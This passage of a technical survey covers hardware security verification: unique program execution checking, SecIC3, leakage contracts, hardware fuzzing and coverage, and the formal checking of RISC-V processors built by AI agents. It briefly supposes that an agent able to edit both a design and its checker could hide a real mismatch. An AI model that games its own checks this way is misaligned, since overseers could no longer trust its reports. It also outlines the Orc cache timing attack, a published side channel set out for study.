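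Writing properties was the main obstacle for the engineers in Dessouky and colleagues' study of planted bugs. With *unique program execution checking* (UPEC), the engineer has much less to specify: the secret, but not the path by which it might leak. In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018) compare two copies of a processor whose memories differ only at one protected location. The property is that every software-visible register holds the same value in both copies on every cycle. The solver can choose any program an ordinary user could run, so a proof covers all of them.

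They applied the method to Rocket, an open-source RISC-V processor. Rocket executes instructions in order, unlike faster processors, which reorder them. When the secret was in main memory but not in the cache, the tool proved in 35 minutes that the secret could not reach any part of the processor, and the manual work took five hours. When the cache also held a copy of the secret, the tool produced 20 alerts, in which the secret reached 23 internal registers that software can't read. For these alerts, the team had to prove by induction that the secret went no further. The main check took three hours of computing, and the case required ten person-days of work.

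The proof assumes that no access to the secret is under way at the start, that the cache follows its protocol and returns equal data for all other locations, and that the operating system never loads the secret. Fadiheh and colleagues argue that these assumptions do not restrict the proof, since they follow from a correct operating system and a correct chip. But the assumptions put both in the trusted base. A kernel bug that copied the secret into a user's memory would leak it without contradicting the proof.

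To see whether the method catches leaks, the team then made Rocket vulnerable. One change let a program bypass a buffer in the cache. The attack it enables, which they named Orc, has three steps:

1. The attacker's program writes to a cache line of its choice, which keeps that line busy for a few cycles.
2. It tries to read the secret, which is forbidden. The processor will raise an exception, but only some cycles later.
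3. The next instruction, already under way, uses the secret as an address. If that address falls on the busy line, the processor has to wait.

The program never receives the secret, but the exception comes later if the guess in step 1 was right, so at most 256 attempts reveal a byte in the paper's simplified cache. The change took 17 lines in a design of about 250,000 and made the processor faster, and the modified processor passed every test in the RISC-V suite. The UPEC check found a full leak in three minutes. A language model asked to speed up a cache could make the same edit, and functional tests would not catch the leak.

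The team found a bug in how the unmodified Rocket locks protected memory ranges. Rocket stores the start and end addresses of a range in separate registers. Locking the end address should also lock the start address, but it did not, so privileged software could move the start of a locked range without a reboot. An ordinary functional check could have found this bug, but only with the right property, which UPEC did not need.

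Later versions of the method handle larger processors. RPTU's *Unique Program Execution Checking*, the developers' own list of findings, has ten entries from 2019 to 2024. They include several forms of Spectre in BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order, and 29 BOOM instructions that could each form a covert channel. In CHERIoT-Ibex, a small core that divides software into compartments, a program could also probe for bits of data outside its own compartment. Four of the ten entries list an available fix.

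Deutschmann and colleagues adapted UPEC to secrets that a program is allowed to process, such as its own encryption keys. The secret may spread through registers that hold data, but it must not affect the control signals that determine timing. The engineer begins by requiring every register to be equal in both copies of the design. Each counterexample shows a register that differs. The engineer allows the difference if the register holds data, and concludes that the design leaks if it holds control information. If the engineer mistakes a control register for data, the proof still fails later, once the difference reaches a control output. On a circuit for the SHA-512 hash function, only 5 of 37 registers had to stay equal for the proof to succeed. With some experience, the whole procedure takes less than an hour.

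### SecIC3

Solver time still limits these proofs. IC3, an algorithm that finds invariants by excluding states, normally treats the two copies as one large circuit, without using the fact that they are copies. To show that a 64-bit register is always equal in both, it has to exclude two patterns for each bit, at least 128 in all. Tan and colleagues add a one-bit flag that is set when the two registers differ, so the algorithm can exclude all of these patterns at once. Their version also uses symmetry: whenever it excludes a state, it excludes the same state with the copies swapped.

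The SecIC3 evaluation covered ten open-source designs, including arithmetic units, a cache, a secure enclave with an encryption unit, and two RISC-V cores, one of them Rocket. Each design had a time limit of one hour. SecIC3 proved eight of the ten, between 2.0 and 49.3 times as fast as the better of two existing tools, and 16.5 times as fast on average. Verification time fell from 92 seconds to about 2 for the enclave, which has about 1.2 million gates in the two-copy circuit, and from 16 minutes to 44 seconds for the cache.

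The better existing tool, rIC3, had already proved the same eight, so SecIC3 was faster but did not prove any more. No version fully proved floating-point multiplication or division. After an hour, SecIC3 had bounded proofs of 15 and 103 cycles for them, compared with 14 and 62 before. No single setting was best in every case, and some made rIC3 several times slower on the enclave.

None of the ten designs is constant-time for all inputs. Tan and colleagues restricted the inputs until the property was true. For Sodor, the smaller core, they allowed only simple arithmetic instructions and no branches. An assumption like this can hide an attack, as the 50,000-cycle assumption did on the lock register. Here it can also be useful, if programmers can learn from it which instructions are safe to use on secrets.

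### What a processor may reveal

A *leakage contract* is an explicit agreement of this kind between hardware and software. For each instruction it lists what an attacker may learn. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, use one called seq-ct, which permits two leaks: which instructions the program executes, and the addresses from which it loads and to which it stores. A processor satisfies a contract if, for any program and any two sets of data:

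`permitted_leaks(data1) = permitted_leaks(data2)  ⇒  observations(data1) = observations(data2)`

The seq-ct contract requires less of the chip than full non-interference does. The programmer must keep secrets out of branch conditions and memory addresses, and the chip designer must make sure that the chip doesn't leak them in any other way. Processors vulnerable to Spectre violate the designer's side of the contract, because they leak secrets through instructions that the program, as written, never executes.

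Ibex, the processor inside OpenTitan, has a mode with a stricter guarantee, that no instruction's timing depends on its data. Deutschmann and colleagues checked this for each class of instruction, starting from any state and covering a window at least as long as the longest operation. With the mode on, arithmetic, multiplication, division and branches all passed. Loads and stores passed only if software avoids misaligned addresses, which straddle two memory words and make Ibex send two memory requests instead of one.

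Whether that is a flaw depends on the contract. Seq-ct allows addresses to leak, so a misaligned access would not violate it. Ibex's guarantee has no such exception, and the leak would matter in a system with a special memory controller that hides addresses. The developers refined their documentation and said they would consider a fix. On CVA6, also known as Ariane, the team had to leave out state-heavy blocks and monitor their interfaces, which cut the state from nearly 700,000 bits to 24,000. Each proof still took about an hour and a half on average. CVA6 delayed some loads because an earlier store was still waiting to write to a different address with the same offset.

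Geier and colleagues looked for contract violations by *fuzzing*, or running many automatically generated tests. Their fuzzer generates a program and two sets of data, and discards the pair if the contract permits an attacker to tell them apart. Otherwise, it runs the program on two simulated copies of the processor, one with each set of data, and counts a difference in running time as a violation. They left out multiplication instructions because the fuzzer found almost immediately that their timing depends on the data.

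On BOOM, the contract also permitted the values of loads to leak, but the fuzzer still found violations quickly. Across 100 campaigns, the best search strategy needed a median of 279 test cases to find the first leak. It favoured programs that made the two copies differ in new or rare ways. A strategy that ignored such differences needed a median of 338.5, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.19). On Rocket, campaigns of up to a million iterations found no violation of seq-ct.

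### Choosing the observer

Rocket has now passed three checks, which differ in what they count as secret and in who is watching.

| Check on Rocket | Secret | Observer sees | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadiheh and colleagues | A memory location forbidden to user programs | Every software-visible register, on every cycle | All user programs, if the cache and operating system are correct |
| Tan and colleagues | The starting contents of the registers | When each instruction completes | All programs within the input restrictions |
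| Geier and colleagues | Data the contract does not permit to leak | When the program ends | The programs the fuzzer generated |

These results do not show that Rocket is free of leaks. The first covers only data that the program may not access, so it does not cover a user's own key when the program processes it legally. Geier and colleagues' simulated observer detects the end of a program by repeatedly checking a memory location, and can miss a difference of a few cycles. They expect an exploitable leak to grow when a program repeats it, which is plausible, but the fuzzer would have to find such a program.

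All these models measure time in clock cycles at a chosen boundary. The Ibex proofs show that, under the stated conditions, the timing of the core's memory requests does not depend on the data. They do not cover how quickly memory responds, which depends on the rest of the chip.

The model does not cover physical effects. Hu and colleagues distinguish functional flows, which travel through the logic, from physical ones such as power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and heat. OpenTitan's developers treat the physical flows separately. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* describes physical measurements on a programmable chip and dedicated simulation tools, which are used because it is very hard to locate the cause of a leak in the RTL from a measurement of the whole chip.

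The repaired multiplier, for example, takes eight steps for every operand, and the proof that `done1` equals `done2` is sound for any number of cycles. But the multiplier adds `x` to `sum` only on steps where the current bit of the secret is 1. If `x` is nonzero, bits of `sum` switch on those steps and stay still on the others, and switching takes power. Someone who measures the chip's power draw closely enough could read the secret bit by bit.

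## Access control and processors: testing guided by coverage

A formal proof needs a property that engineers can state exactly and a block small enough for the solver to handle. Much of a chip doesn't meet both conditions, so engineers rely on simulation for those parts.

OpenTitan, the open-source security chip from the hacking contests, contains a block that controls which memory requests may pass between parts of the chip. Software can set up 32 address ranges and specify, for each, whether requests may read, write or execute there and which of 16 roles (labels identifying the sender) may send them. The block denies any request that matches none of the ranges. Wrongly allowing a single request could expose protected memory to an attacker, and there are far too many combinations of settings and requests to test them all.

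### Constrained-random testing

*SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 automatic test generators, known as hardware fuzzers. It uses this block to explain *constrained-random testing*, the most common way to test a design in simulation. Engineers write rules for generating random tests, and the simulator generates as many as the schedule allows. Each test starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so anyone can replay a failure exactly.

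The testbench uses the seed to draw a configuration of the block, with its ranges and permissions, and then a sequence of requests, each with an address, data and a command. Constraints keep the ranges valid and the requests well formed. Weights favour situations where mistakes are likely. Addresses fall in or near a selected range 98 percent of the time and at the extremes of the address space the other 2 percent, and an enabled permission has twice the weight of a disabled one. If the testbench drew 32-bit addresses uniformly, a request would land in a given 4-kilobyte range about once in a million tries. It would hit the range's last address, where a designer might have written "less than" instead of "at most", about once in four billion.

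In the oracle for this block, a *monitor* records each request and its response. A reference model computes what the block should have done with the same request and settings, and a *scoreboard* compares that result with the recorded response. The oracle also includes assertions, which check rules that need no model, for instance that every request completes and that a denied read returns only zeros.

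A mismatch on the scoreboard can come from an error in the model or in the design. lowRISC reports that 44 of the block's 50 stress tests and 18 of 20 short tests of the roles passed in a nightly run from May 2026. All eight failures came from one check, where the model predicted a 1 in an interrupt register and the design returned 0. The same check also failed in a run lowRISC published in January. The log doesn't show whether the model or the design is wrong, so an engineer has to investigate.

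The oracle checks only the situations that the tests produce. To find missing situations, engineers write a functional coverage model, which lists the situations that the tests should include. In the review's outline, the list combines every range with every permission and every decision. If these were listed separately, tests could cover all the ranges and both decisions without ever denying a request to range 7. OpenTitan's *AC_RANGE_CHECK DV document* describes seven groups of situations. One pairs each of the 32 ranges with each of the 16 roles, for 512 pairs before separating reads from writes. Others cover requests that match no range and the lock on each range.

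After a run, engineers go through the situations that never occurred. They may change a weight, write a test for one particular situation, or document why it can't happen. Then they run the tests again.

### Fuzzing as the same loop

*Fuzzing* automates that last step. The technique comes from software, where Google's OSS-Fuzz service has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. A hardware fuzzer repeats this loop:

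1. It picks an earlier input from its collection, the *corpus*.
2. It changes the input, for instance by flipping bits or replacing instructions.
3. An adapter, the *harness*, turns the result into signals on the design's pins, requests on a bus, or a program for a processor.
4. The simulator runs the design, while the fuzzer measures coverage and an oracle checks for failures.
5. If the run covered something new, the fuzzer adds the input to the corpus.

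Keeping inputs that reach new states can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a state machine opens a debug port after four consecutive correct one-byte commands. A random four-byte sequence succeeds on average once in 4.3 billion tries. If the fuzzer keeps every input that reaches a new state and tries random next bytes from there, it needs about 256 tries per command, roughly a thousand in total. But this works only if the feedback registers each partial success. If the design collects all four bytes and compares them at once, the feedback is the same for three correct bytes as for none, and the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

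A crash often reveals a software bug, but a simulator rarely crashes when the simulated chip misbehaves, so a hardware fuzzer needs an explicit oracle. Otherwise, hardware fuzzing is becoming harder to distinguish from constrained-random testing. Abarajithan and colleagues note that simulators from Cadence and Siemens now infer which random inputs lead to which coverage.

### What full coverage leaves open

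Simulators can measure several kinds of coverage. They derive the first four in this table automatically from the RTL, and these four make up structural coverage.

| Metric | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Line | Each line of RTL that ran at least once |
| Branch | Each outcome of each decision, such as both sides of an `if` |
| Toggle | Each bit that changed from 0 to 1 and back |
| State machine | Each state that the design entered and each transition it took |
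| Functional | Each situation on the engineers' list that occurred |

All of these metrics record that something happened but discard most of the circumstances. The review gives an example with four switches, each using one control bit to select between two signals. If a test sets all four bits to 1 and then back to 0, every bit has changed in both directions, so toggle coverage of the switches is 100 percent. But the four bits have 16 possible settings in each cycle, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences over ten cycles. The test may not have triggered a fault that requires the second switch to change just before the third.

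The lock register that opens by itself after 65,536 cycles gives another example, if its designer writes the update as a single expression:

`lock <= lock ? (count != 65535) : set_lock;`

This line runs on every tick outside reset, so line coverage is complete almost immediately. Toggle coverage takes longer, because the top bit of the counter does not become 1 until the count reaches 32,768. If the test then resets the block, every bit of the lock and the counter has changed both ways, even though the count got only halfway to the bug. A finer metric, *condition coverage*, would show that the comparison with 65,535 has never been false, and an engineer who followed up that gap would find the bug.

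Structural coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the designer of the access-control block had forgotten to check roles on execute requests, the report would have no line to mark as missed. The functional list could include that situation, and the reference model would then flag the wrong decision if the model's author had remembered the rule.

### What 52 fuzzers look for

Abarajithan and colleagues classified the fuzzers by oracle. Some fuzzers have more than one oracle, so the numbers in this table add up to more than 52.

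| Oracle | Fuzzers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference model | 21 |
| Assertions, protocol checks and similar rules | 13 |
| Comparison between runs, states or implementations | 11 |
| Specialised model, for instance of leakage or of known kinds of vulnerability | 8 |
| None of their own | 8 |

Of the eight fuzzers without an oracle, two leave it to the user to detect failures, and six report only what their tests covered or reached. Such a fuzzer can reach 100 percent coverage on a broken design without reporting a problem. Ten of the twelve fuzzers aimed at single blocks report no bugs in their evaluations.

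The most popular oracle, a reference model, is known to miss some flaws. *SoK*, another review (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), explains that a processor's reference model reproduces what a programmer can see but omits the low-level details, so it misses leaks such as Spectre. A model can also omit required behaviour. *VeriSegue* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemmini, an open-source AI accelerator, and counted 53 failed hardware assertions that its reference model did not detect.

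Feedback is even less closely tied to security than the oracles are. In 32 of the 52 fuzzers, it comes from the structure of the design, such as lines, branches or register states. Only ten take it from a threat model or a security property, including HyperFuzzing and the leakage-contract fuzzer of the previous section. HyperFuzzing models an attacker who can run untrusted firmware, write to the on-chip network and flip bits in memory, and it favours inputs that produce new pairs of consecutive attacker actions. Only NoCFuzzer uses the functional coverage that engineers write for constrained-random testing. In *Focus Session*, Chen, Muttathil and colleagues (2026) also call line, branch and toggle coverage poor guidance for goals such as confidentiality and isolation.

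Structural feedback is popular because tools can derive it automatically from the RTL, while someone has to write a threat model. A fuzzer without a threat model can still find security bugs, since many vulnerabilities are functional errors in security-critical logic, but it doesn't prioritize inputs that an attacker would choose.

The review also found little evidence that fuzzers beat the testing that chip companies already do. Many papers compare a new fuzzer only with other fuzzers or with uniformly random inputs, which are easy to beat for the reason the 4-kilobyte range shows. NoCFuzzer, which tests the networks that connect blocks on a chip, is a rare exception. Its developers compared it with constrained-random testing in the same environment, with the same coverage targets. Constrained-random testing completed an easy group of targets faster, while the fuzzer reached harder ones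 that random testing did not reach within the budget. The results depended heavily on the harness, and the fuzzer did worse than random testing when each changed byte affected several queues in the network at once.

### Planted bugs

Engineers use coverage as a stand-in for finding bugs, so it matters whether fuzzers that reach higher coverage also find more bugs. Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Encarsia* by planting bugs in processors. Counting the new bugs that each fuzzer finds doesn't answer the question, because researchers test different versions of different processors, and the easy bugs are found and fixed first. Before planting any bugs, the team traced all 177 known bugs they studied in open-source RISC-V processors to two patterns. In a signal mix-up, the designer connects the wrong signal. In Ibex, for example, a designer used a partial result of an access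 check instead of the final one, which allowed unauthorised access to debug registers. In a broken conditional, a case is missing or a condition is too loose.

The team's program automatically inserts such faults into a design, and a formal tool then proves that each fault can change something visible to software. The resulting collection has 90 bugs, 30 in each of three processors. According to the researchers' summary of *Encarsia*, the fuzzers DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each found 41.67 percent of the bugs in two of those processors, Rocket and BOOM, and a third fuzzer, Cascade, found 40 percent. Those percentages correspond to 25 and 24 of the 60 bugs.

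DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz generate their programs in the same way but measure coverage differently, and they found exactly the same bugs. Both still found them when the researchers switched off the coverage feedback. Different starting programs, however, exposed different bugs. Cascade, which uses no coverage feedback, found its bugs much faster. The researchers suspect that almost any program adds some coverage in a processor, because many parts work at once, so the feedback barely separates useful inputs from useless ones.

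The result holds for two structural metrics, both of which track control registers. The experiment did not test functional coverage. The detection rates are also inexact. In Bölcskei and colleagues' reruns with a different software setup, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz caught three more bugs, which they suspect was due to different versions of the simulator or the reference model. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found this for software, though with bugs planted by other methods. The collection also leaves out leaks that affect only timing, because each planted bug has to change something visible to software.

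The fuzzers missed some bugs because they never generated certain instructions, or because filters meant to hide known bugs also hid new ones. Other missed bugs involved rare internal events, such as a full buffer that drops a value. A test can also execute the faulty logic without exposing the bug. *HiFuzz* (2026), which uses the same bugs, counts a detection only when the wrong value reaches a result that software can see.

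Later work also suggests that good starting inputs matter more than high coverage. *SimFuzz* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 42 test programs that had exposed bugs in the past. Before any fuzzing, these covered 66.4 percent of the switches in the design, about the same as 1,000 programs from Cascade's generator. Varying the programs without coverage feedback then exposed 17 bugs, 14 of them new, in three processors, although coverage never rose above 73.22 percent. In *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026), a fuzzer that uses a language model reached 88.1 percent condition coverage with coverage guidance. Adding knowledge of past bugs raised this only to 89.2 percent but significantly improved the detection of Encarsia's bugs. Without either kind of guidance, the language model found none of them.

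*SymbFuzz* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It detects when coverage stops rising and then uses a solver to find inputs that reach the parts still uncovered. In its test designs, it found every bug that earlier fuzzers had found and 14 more, including a vulnerability in OpenTitan. This result shows that gaps in coverage can guide a search well, but it doesn't separate the effect of the coverage measure from that of the solver or of the assertions that the fuzzer uses as its oracle.

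Restricting the inputs saves time but can exclude important tests. Murali and colleagues compare three programs that search finished x86 processors for undocumented instructions. Sandsifter tried 937 million instructions and found 3.96 million undocumented ones. UISFuzz skipped parts of the instruction format that seemed irrelevant, so it needed only 131 million tries, but it found only 2.16 million. SkipScan was more selective about what it skipped and found as many as Sandsifter in 242 million tries.

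### Forty-two bugs in two processors

The processor CVA6 is one of the most tested open designs. Nineteen of the 52 fuzzers in the review had been run on it, alone or inside a larger system. *VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) still found 42 previously unknown bugs, at least 24 of them in CVA6 and the rest in XiangShan, a faster open processor.

The researchers' program, VSpector, found the bugs without running tests. It uses a language model to split the official RISC-V documents into rules. For each rule, the model looks for the RTL that implements it and checks whether the code complies. It then rechecks every suspected violation against the full specification and the rest of the code. Across both processors, VSpector checked 5,685 rules, flagged 1,083 possible violations and kept 217 after the second check. The researchers inspected all 217 by hand and confirmed 148, which came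 from 73 distinct bugs. Other people had already reported or fixed 31 of the bugs. Developers have fixed 19 of the 42 new ones and confirmed another 11. The model calls cost $909 in total.

For comparison, the team ran DiveFuzz, a recent processor fuzzer, for 24 hours on each design. It executed 362,368 programs and compared the results with a reference model. It found two of the 73 bugs, neither of them new, and four other bugs that VSpector had missed.

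One of the new bugs shows how an oracle can miss a failure. When a performance counter in XiangShan overflows, the processor should raise an interrupt. If software writes to the pending-interrupt register in the same cycle, the interrupt is lost. Both common reference models fix these counters at zero, which the specification permits, so their counters never overflow. To avoid false alarms, XiangShan's test framework copies the interrupt bit from the design into the model, so the comparison passes whether or not the interrupt arrives.

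Another bug is hard to find because triggering it takes a specific sequence of inputs. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one processor, uses a fence instruction to make the processor discard old address translations. XiangShan should ignore certain reserved bits in the instruction's operand, but it reads two of them, and if either is 1, the old translation stays. In the worst case, a virtual machine could keep using memory that the hypervisor had taken away. To expose the bug, a test has to switch on two-stage address translation, load a translation, change the table it came from, issue the fence with one of those two bits set, and then access the same page again. A generator could produce each step, but DiveFuzz did not find the bug in 24 hours.

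The comparison favours VSpector because it uses VSpector's own list of 73 bugs. Another fuzzer, a longer run or different settings might have found more. Still, the two methods together found 77 bugs and had only two in common, which suggests that neither list is near complete. VSpector doesn't provide a guarantee either, because the language model's judgement that the code obeys a rule can be wrong, and the study did not measure how often this happens.

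### What a clean campaign supports

Suppose a test campaign ends without a failure. If the tests were independent random draws, statistics gives a precise conclusion. Let p be the probability that one such test fails. Then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  −ln(0.05)/n  ≈  3/n
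```

In the nightly run on OpenTitan's access-control block, a stress test with resets at random moments passed with all 50 seeds. The failure rate for tests of that kind is therefore below about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The faulty Pentium divider failed once in 9 billion random divisions. To show with the same confidence that another divider fails less often, an engineer would need to run 27 billion random divisions without an error.

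The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, suppose a block fails for only one 32-bit address. After a million clean tests with uniformly drawn addresses, the bound on the failure rate is three in a million. The true rate is one in 4.3 billion, which is within the bound, but an attacker who knows the address can trigger the failure every time. More tests would lower the bound without making the attack any less likely to succeed, unless one of them happened to hit the address.

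Weighted draws can help if the weights match the attacker's likely choices, as the emphasis on range boundaries does for some attacks. But the result then depends on how well the engineers predicted the attack, which the formula doesn't account for.

The 3/n formula also doesn't apply directly to fuzzing, because each new input depends on what earlier inputs covered, so the tests are not independent. With or without fuzzing, a "failure" means one that the oracle detects, so any number of tests that used the copied bit would miss the lost interrupt in XiangShan. After a change to the design, the old results describe only the previous version, and repeating the same seeds doesn't provide a new random sample.

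Thomas (2025) points out that fuzzers for RTL typically run a processor in a minimal system, for instance without its main memory chips, and so miss vulnerabilities that arise when the components interact. Finding no vulnerabilities in the processor alone therefore does not rule these out.

Coverage is much more dependable for planning, because a gap shows what hasn't been tested. If no test has sent a write request from role 9 to range 12, then no test has checked the block's decision in that case. Engineers can act on that immediately. The percentage also helps them notice when more random tests have stopped adding coverage, so that they can change the weights or switch methods. HyPFuzz, one of the fuzzers in the review, passes uncovered points to a formal tool, which constructs a test that reaches them. He and colleagues use a solver to remove points that no input can reach, so that engineers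 don't spend days trying to cover them.

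## Processors designed by AI agents: simulation against bounded proof

RISC-V is a public instruction set, which lists the instructions a processor must understand and defines what each one does. In 2026, AI agents, language models that run tools and revise their own work for hours, wrote complete RISC-V processors. Verkor, a chip-design startup, ran test programs on its agent's processor and compared the results with those of a reference model. Another project, the Auto-Arch Tournament, also checked every change with a set of bounded proofs, which cover all programs but only for a fixed number of clock cycles.

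### A processor from 219 words

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that built a processor called VerCore in 12 hours. The agent's input was a 219-word document specifying RV32I, the basic 32-bit RISC-V instruction set, plus multiplication, in a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once. The processor had to average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the goals were a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors. The agent was also instructed to compare its design with Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor one instruction at a time.

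The agent wrote a design proposal, and other instances of the agent reviewed it. The review of the multiplier covered seven scenarios, such as a branch during a multiplication, and ended in approval with two major and three minor concerns. The agent then wrote the RTL and a testbench for each module, and moved on only when the tests passed. Finally, it built a testbench for the whole processor, which ran compiled programs and compared VerCore's registers and memory accesses with Spike's. The many programs tested included MD5, which computes a checksum, and CoreMark itself.

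The paper reproduces the agent's notes on one mismatch. The third register write should have put 0x3224 into register x2 (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number), but VerCore wrote 0x300c into x5. The agent turned the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and worked back to the cause:

1. The instruction at address 0x2008 was a jump to 0x2020.
2. Before the jump took effect, the pipeline had already fetched the next instruction in memory, at 0x200c.
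3. The processor should have discarded, or flushed, that instruction, but the flush logic was faulty and let it continue.
4. The instruction adds a constant to its own address and stores the sum in x5, which is where 0x300c came from.

The agent then fixed the bug and reran the tests. A bug like this is easy to expose because almost every program uses jump instructions. Once all the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed and produced a chip layout that runs at 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target.

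Krishna and colleagues name extremely high functional test coverage as the chief constraint on commercial chips, but they report no structural or functional coverage figures for VerCore, and no formal proofs. Their evidence is that VerCore agreed with Spike on the programs the agent chose to run. The agent also wrote the testbench that made the comparison and adjusted the design to suit it. According to the proposal, VerCore suppresses writes to register x0 so that they don't appear in the Spike checker. This is harmless because x0 always holds zero, but an agent that can change both the design and its checker could also remove a mismatch that matters.

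The developers found that the input document had to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable". Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes built a processor that handled branches significantly worse. With the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and made sure the processor met the target. The 219 words contain no security requirement, so the agent had no security target to measure.

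### A tournament with a formal gate

In the Auto-Arch Tournament, a 2026 project by F. S. Bonetto, agents try to make a working processor faster. Bonetto also presents it as HWE Bench, a benchmark of how well language models develop hardware. An unrelated benchmark from researchers at Peking University, *HWE-Bench* (2026), tests agents on repairing 417 real bugs from open-source hardware projects.

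The tournament's first processor is a plain five-stage pipeline for RV32IM, the basic instruction set plus multiplication and division. In AI Beat's account, each round starts with one agent proposing a change, such as predicting that backward branches will be taken. Another agent edits a separate copy of the RTL. If that copy passes the formal checks and a simulation against a reference model, software lays it out for an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reprogram, and measures its CoreMark score. The project keeps the change only if the score rises.

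In just under ten hours the agents made 73 proposals, and the project kept 10. The other 63 either failed a check or didn't improve speed. AI Beat doesn't break them down further, so it is unclear how often the proofs stopped a faulty processor, which would be the most useful figure for judging the formal gate.

The score rose from 301 to 577 CoreMark iterations per second, as the clock rate rose 47 percent, to 199 MHz, and the work done per cycle rose about 30 percent. These speeds are estimates. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) point out in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* that the standard evaluation simulates CoreMark and multiplies the result by the clock rate the layout software predicts, without running the benchmark on a physical board.

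### How riscv-formal checks an instruction

The formal checks come from riscv-formal, an open-source framework that Clifford Wolf developed and the company YosysHQ maintains. It requires the processor to have an extra output port, the RISC-V Formal Interface (RVFI). An instruction *retires* when the processor makes its effects final. For every retired instruction, the port reports the following:

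- the instruction itself and its place in the program's order
- its address, and the address of the instruction that should follow
- the registers it read and wrote, with their values
- any memory it accessed, with the data
- whether it caused a trap, which hands control to an error handler

Each kind of instruction has its own check. Wolf, in *End-to-end formal ISA verification of RISC-V processors with riscv-formal*, gives the model for ADDI, which adds a constant to a register. Rewritten in words, it requires:

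```
if the retired instruction is an ADDI:
    value written  = value read + constant     (0 if the target is x0)
    next address   = own address + 4
    memory access  = none
    trap           = none
```

RV32I has 37 ordinary instructions, and the multiplication and division extension adds eight, so a processor like the tournament's needs 45 such checks.

An instruction check examines one instruction's report and assumes the read values in it are correct. Consistency checks compare the reports of different instructions. One requires that a value read from a register match the last value written there. Another requires each instruction to start at the address that the previous instruction's report lists as next. YosysHQ's *Verification procedure* also lists checks that the processor never freezes and never retires the same instruction twice.

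VerCore's flush bug shows why both kinds of check are necessary. If VerCore had an RVFI port, the stray instruction at 0x200c would pass its own check, since 0x300c is the correct sum for an instruction at that address. But the port would report 0x2020 as the jump's next address and 0x200c as the address of the instruction that followed, so the address check would fail.

### All short runs, or a few long ones

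These checks are bounded by default. For an instruction check, the solver considers all possible instructions and data over a chosen number of cycles after reset, then checks any instruction that retires at the end. Ten 32-bit instruction words have 2³²⁰ possible combinations, and the solver covers all those that fit within the bound. Wolf describes the main purpose as "bug hunting", though some of the checks extend to unbounded proofs on some processors.

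Bounded checks find bugs that ordinary programs don't trigger. The one Wolf saw most often involves JALR, an instruction that jumps to the sum of a register and a constant. The processor must set the lowest bit of the sum to zero before jumping. YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* explains that compilers nearly always produce sums in which that bit is already zero, so a processor that skips this step still runs compiled programs correctly. VerCore's design proposal includes the step. But if the agent had left it out of the RTL, comparing the MD5 and CoreMark runs with Spike would probably not have revealed the mistake, because both are compiled programs. Only a test aimed at that step would have revealed it, and the paper does not list the module tests. A bounded check needs only a few cycles to find the bug, because the solver can choose an odd sum.

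In another of YosysHQ's examples, software could start a division, reset the processor, and divide again straight away. With the right timing, the second division returned the result of the first. A testbench that resets once and then runs a program to the end can't find this bug. RISC-V International, the organisation behind the instruction set, describes a processor that raised an address error for a branch it was not going to take. Formal verification caught the bug without a check written for that case, whereas simulation would have needed a test aimed at it.

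Simulation can cover many more cycles of a run than a bounded check. At VerCore's reported speed, one CoreMark iteration takes about 450,000 cycles. The faulty lock register, which opens after 65,537 cycles, would open during the first iteration if software had set it at the start. A bounded check of 20 cycles, for example, would end long before the register opened. Wolf warns that the bound is hard to choose, since a deep check may never finish and a shallow one misses important states. He suggests measuring how many cycles the interesting events need, or planting bugs to see which bound exposes them.

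Agent-written processors can have behaviour that appears only late in a run. Itoh and Kadomoto, at the University of Tokyo, supervised agents that developed a processor able to execute instructions out of order. One version with a new branch predictor used fewer cycles in a trial of ten CoreMark iterations, but 9.98 percent more over 8,000 iterations on an FPGA. At iteration 238, the logic that decides when a load from memory must wait for earlier stores had entered a state it could not leave. This affected only speed, so a functional check would have passed however long it ran, but an error that corrupts data could appear just as late.

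The tournament is better protected than VerCore on this point because it uses both methods. The proofs cover unusual instruction sequences, and the simulations cover long runs of normal ones.

### What a passed set of checks leaves out

Whoever writes riscv-formal's configuration file has to select the checks, because the framework generates a check only if the file gives a depth for it. Two further checks are outside the set that the framework generates automatically. One establishes that the processor can't retire an instruction without a trap unless the instruction checks cover it. Without this check, a processor could contain an undocumented instruction that writes to memory and still pass all 45 instruction checks, because none of them applies to that instruction.

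The second is an equivalence check between the processor with its RVFI port and the processor without it. Manufacturers would normally leave the port out, and this check shows that the proofs still apply when they do. It does not show that the port's reports are accurate. If the port kept its own copy of the registers, for example, the consistency checks could pass on the copy while the real registers held different values.

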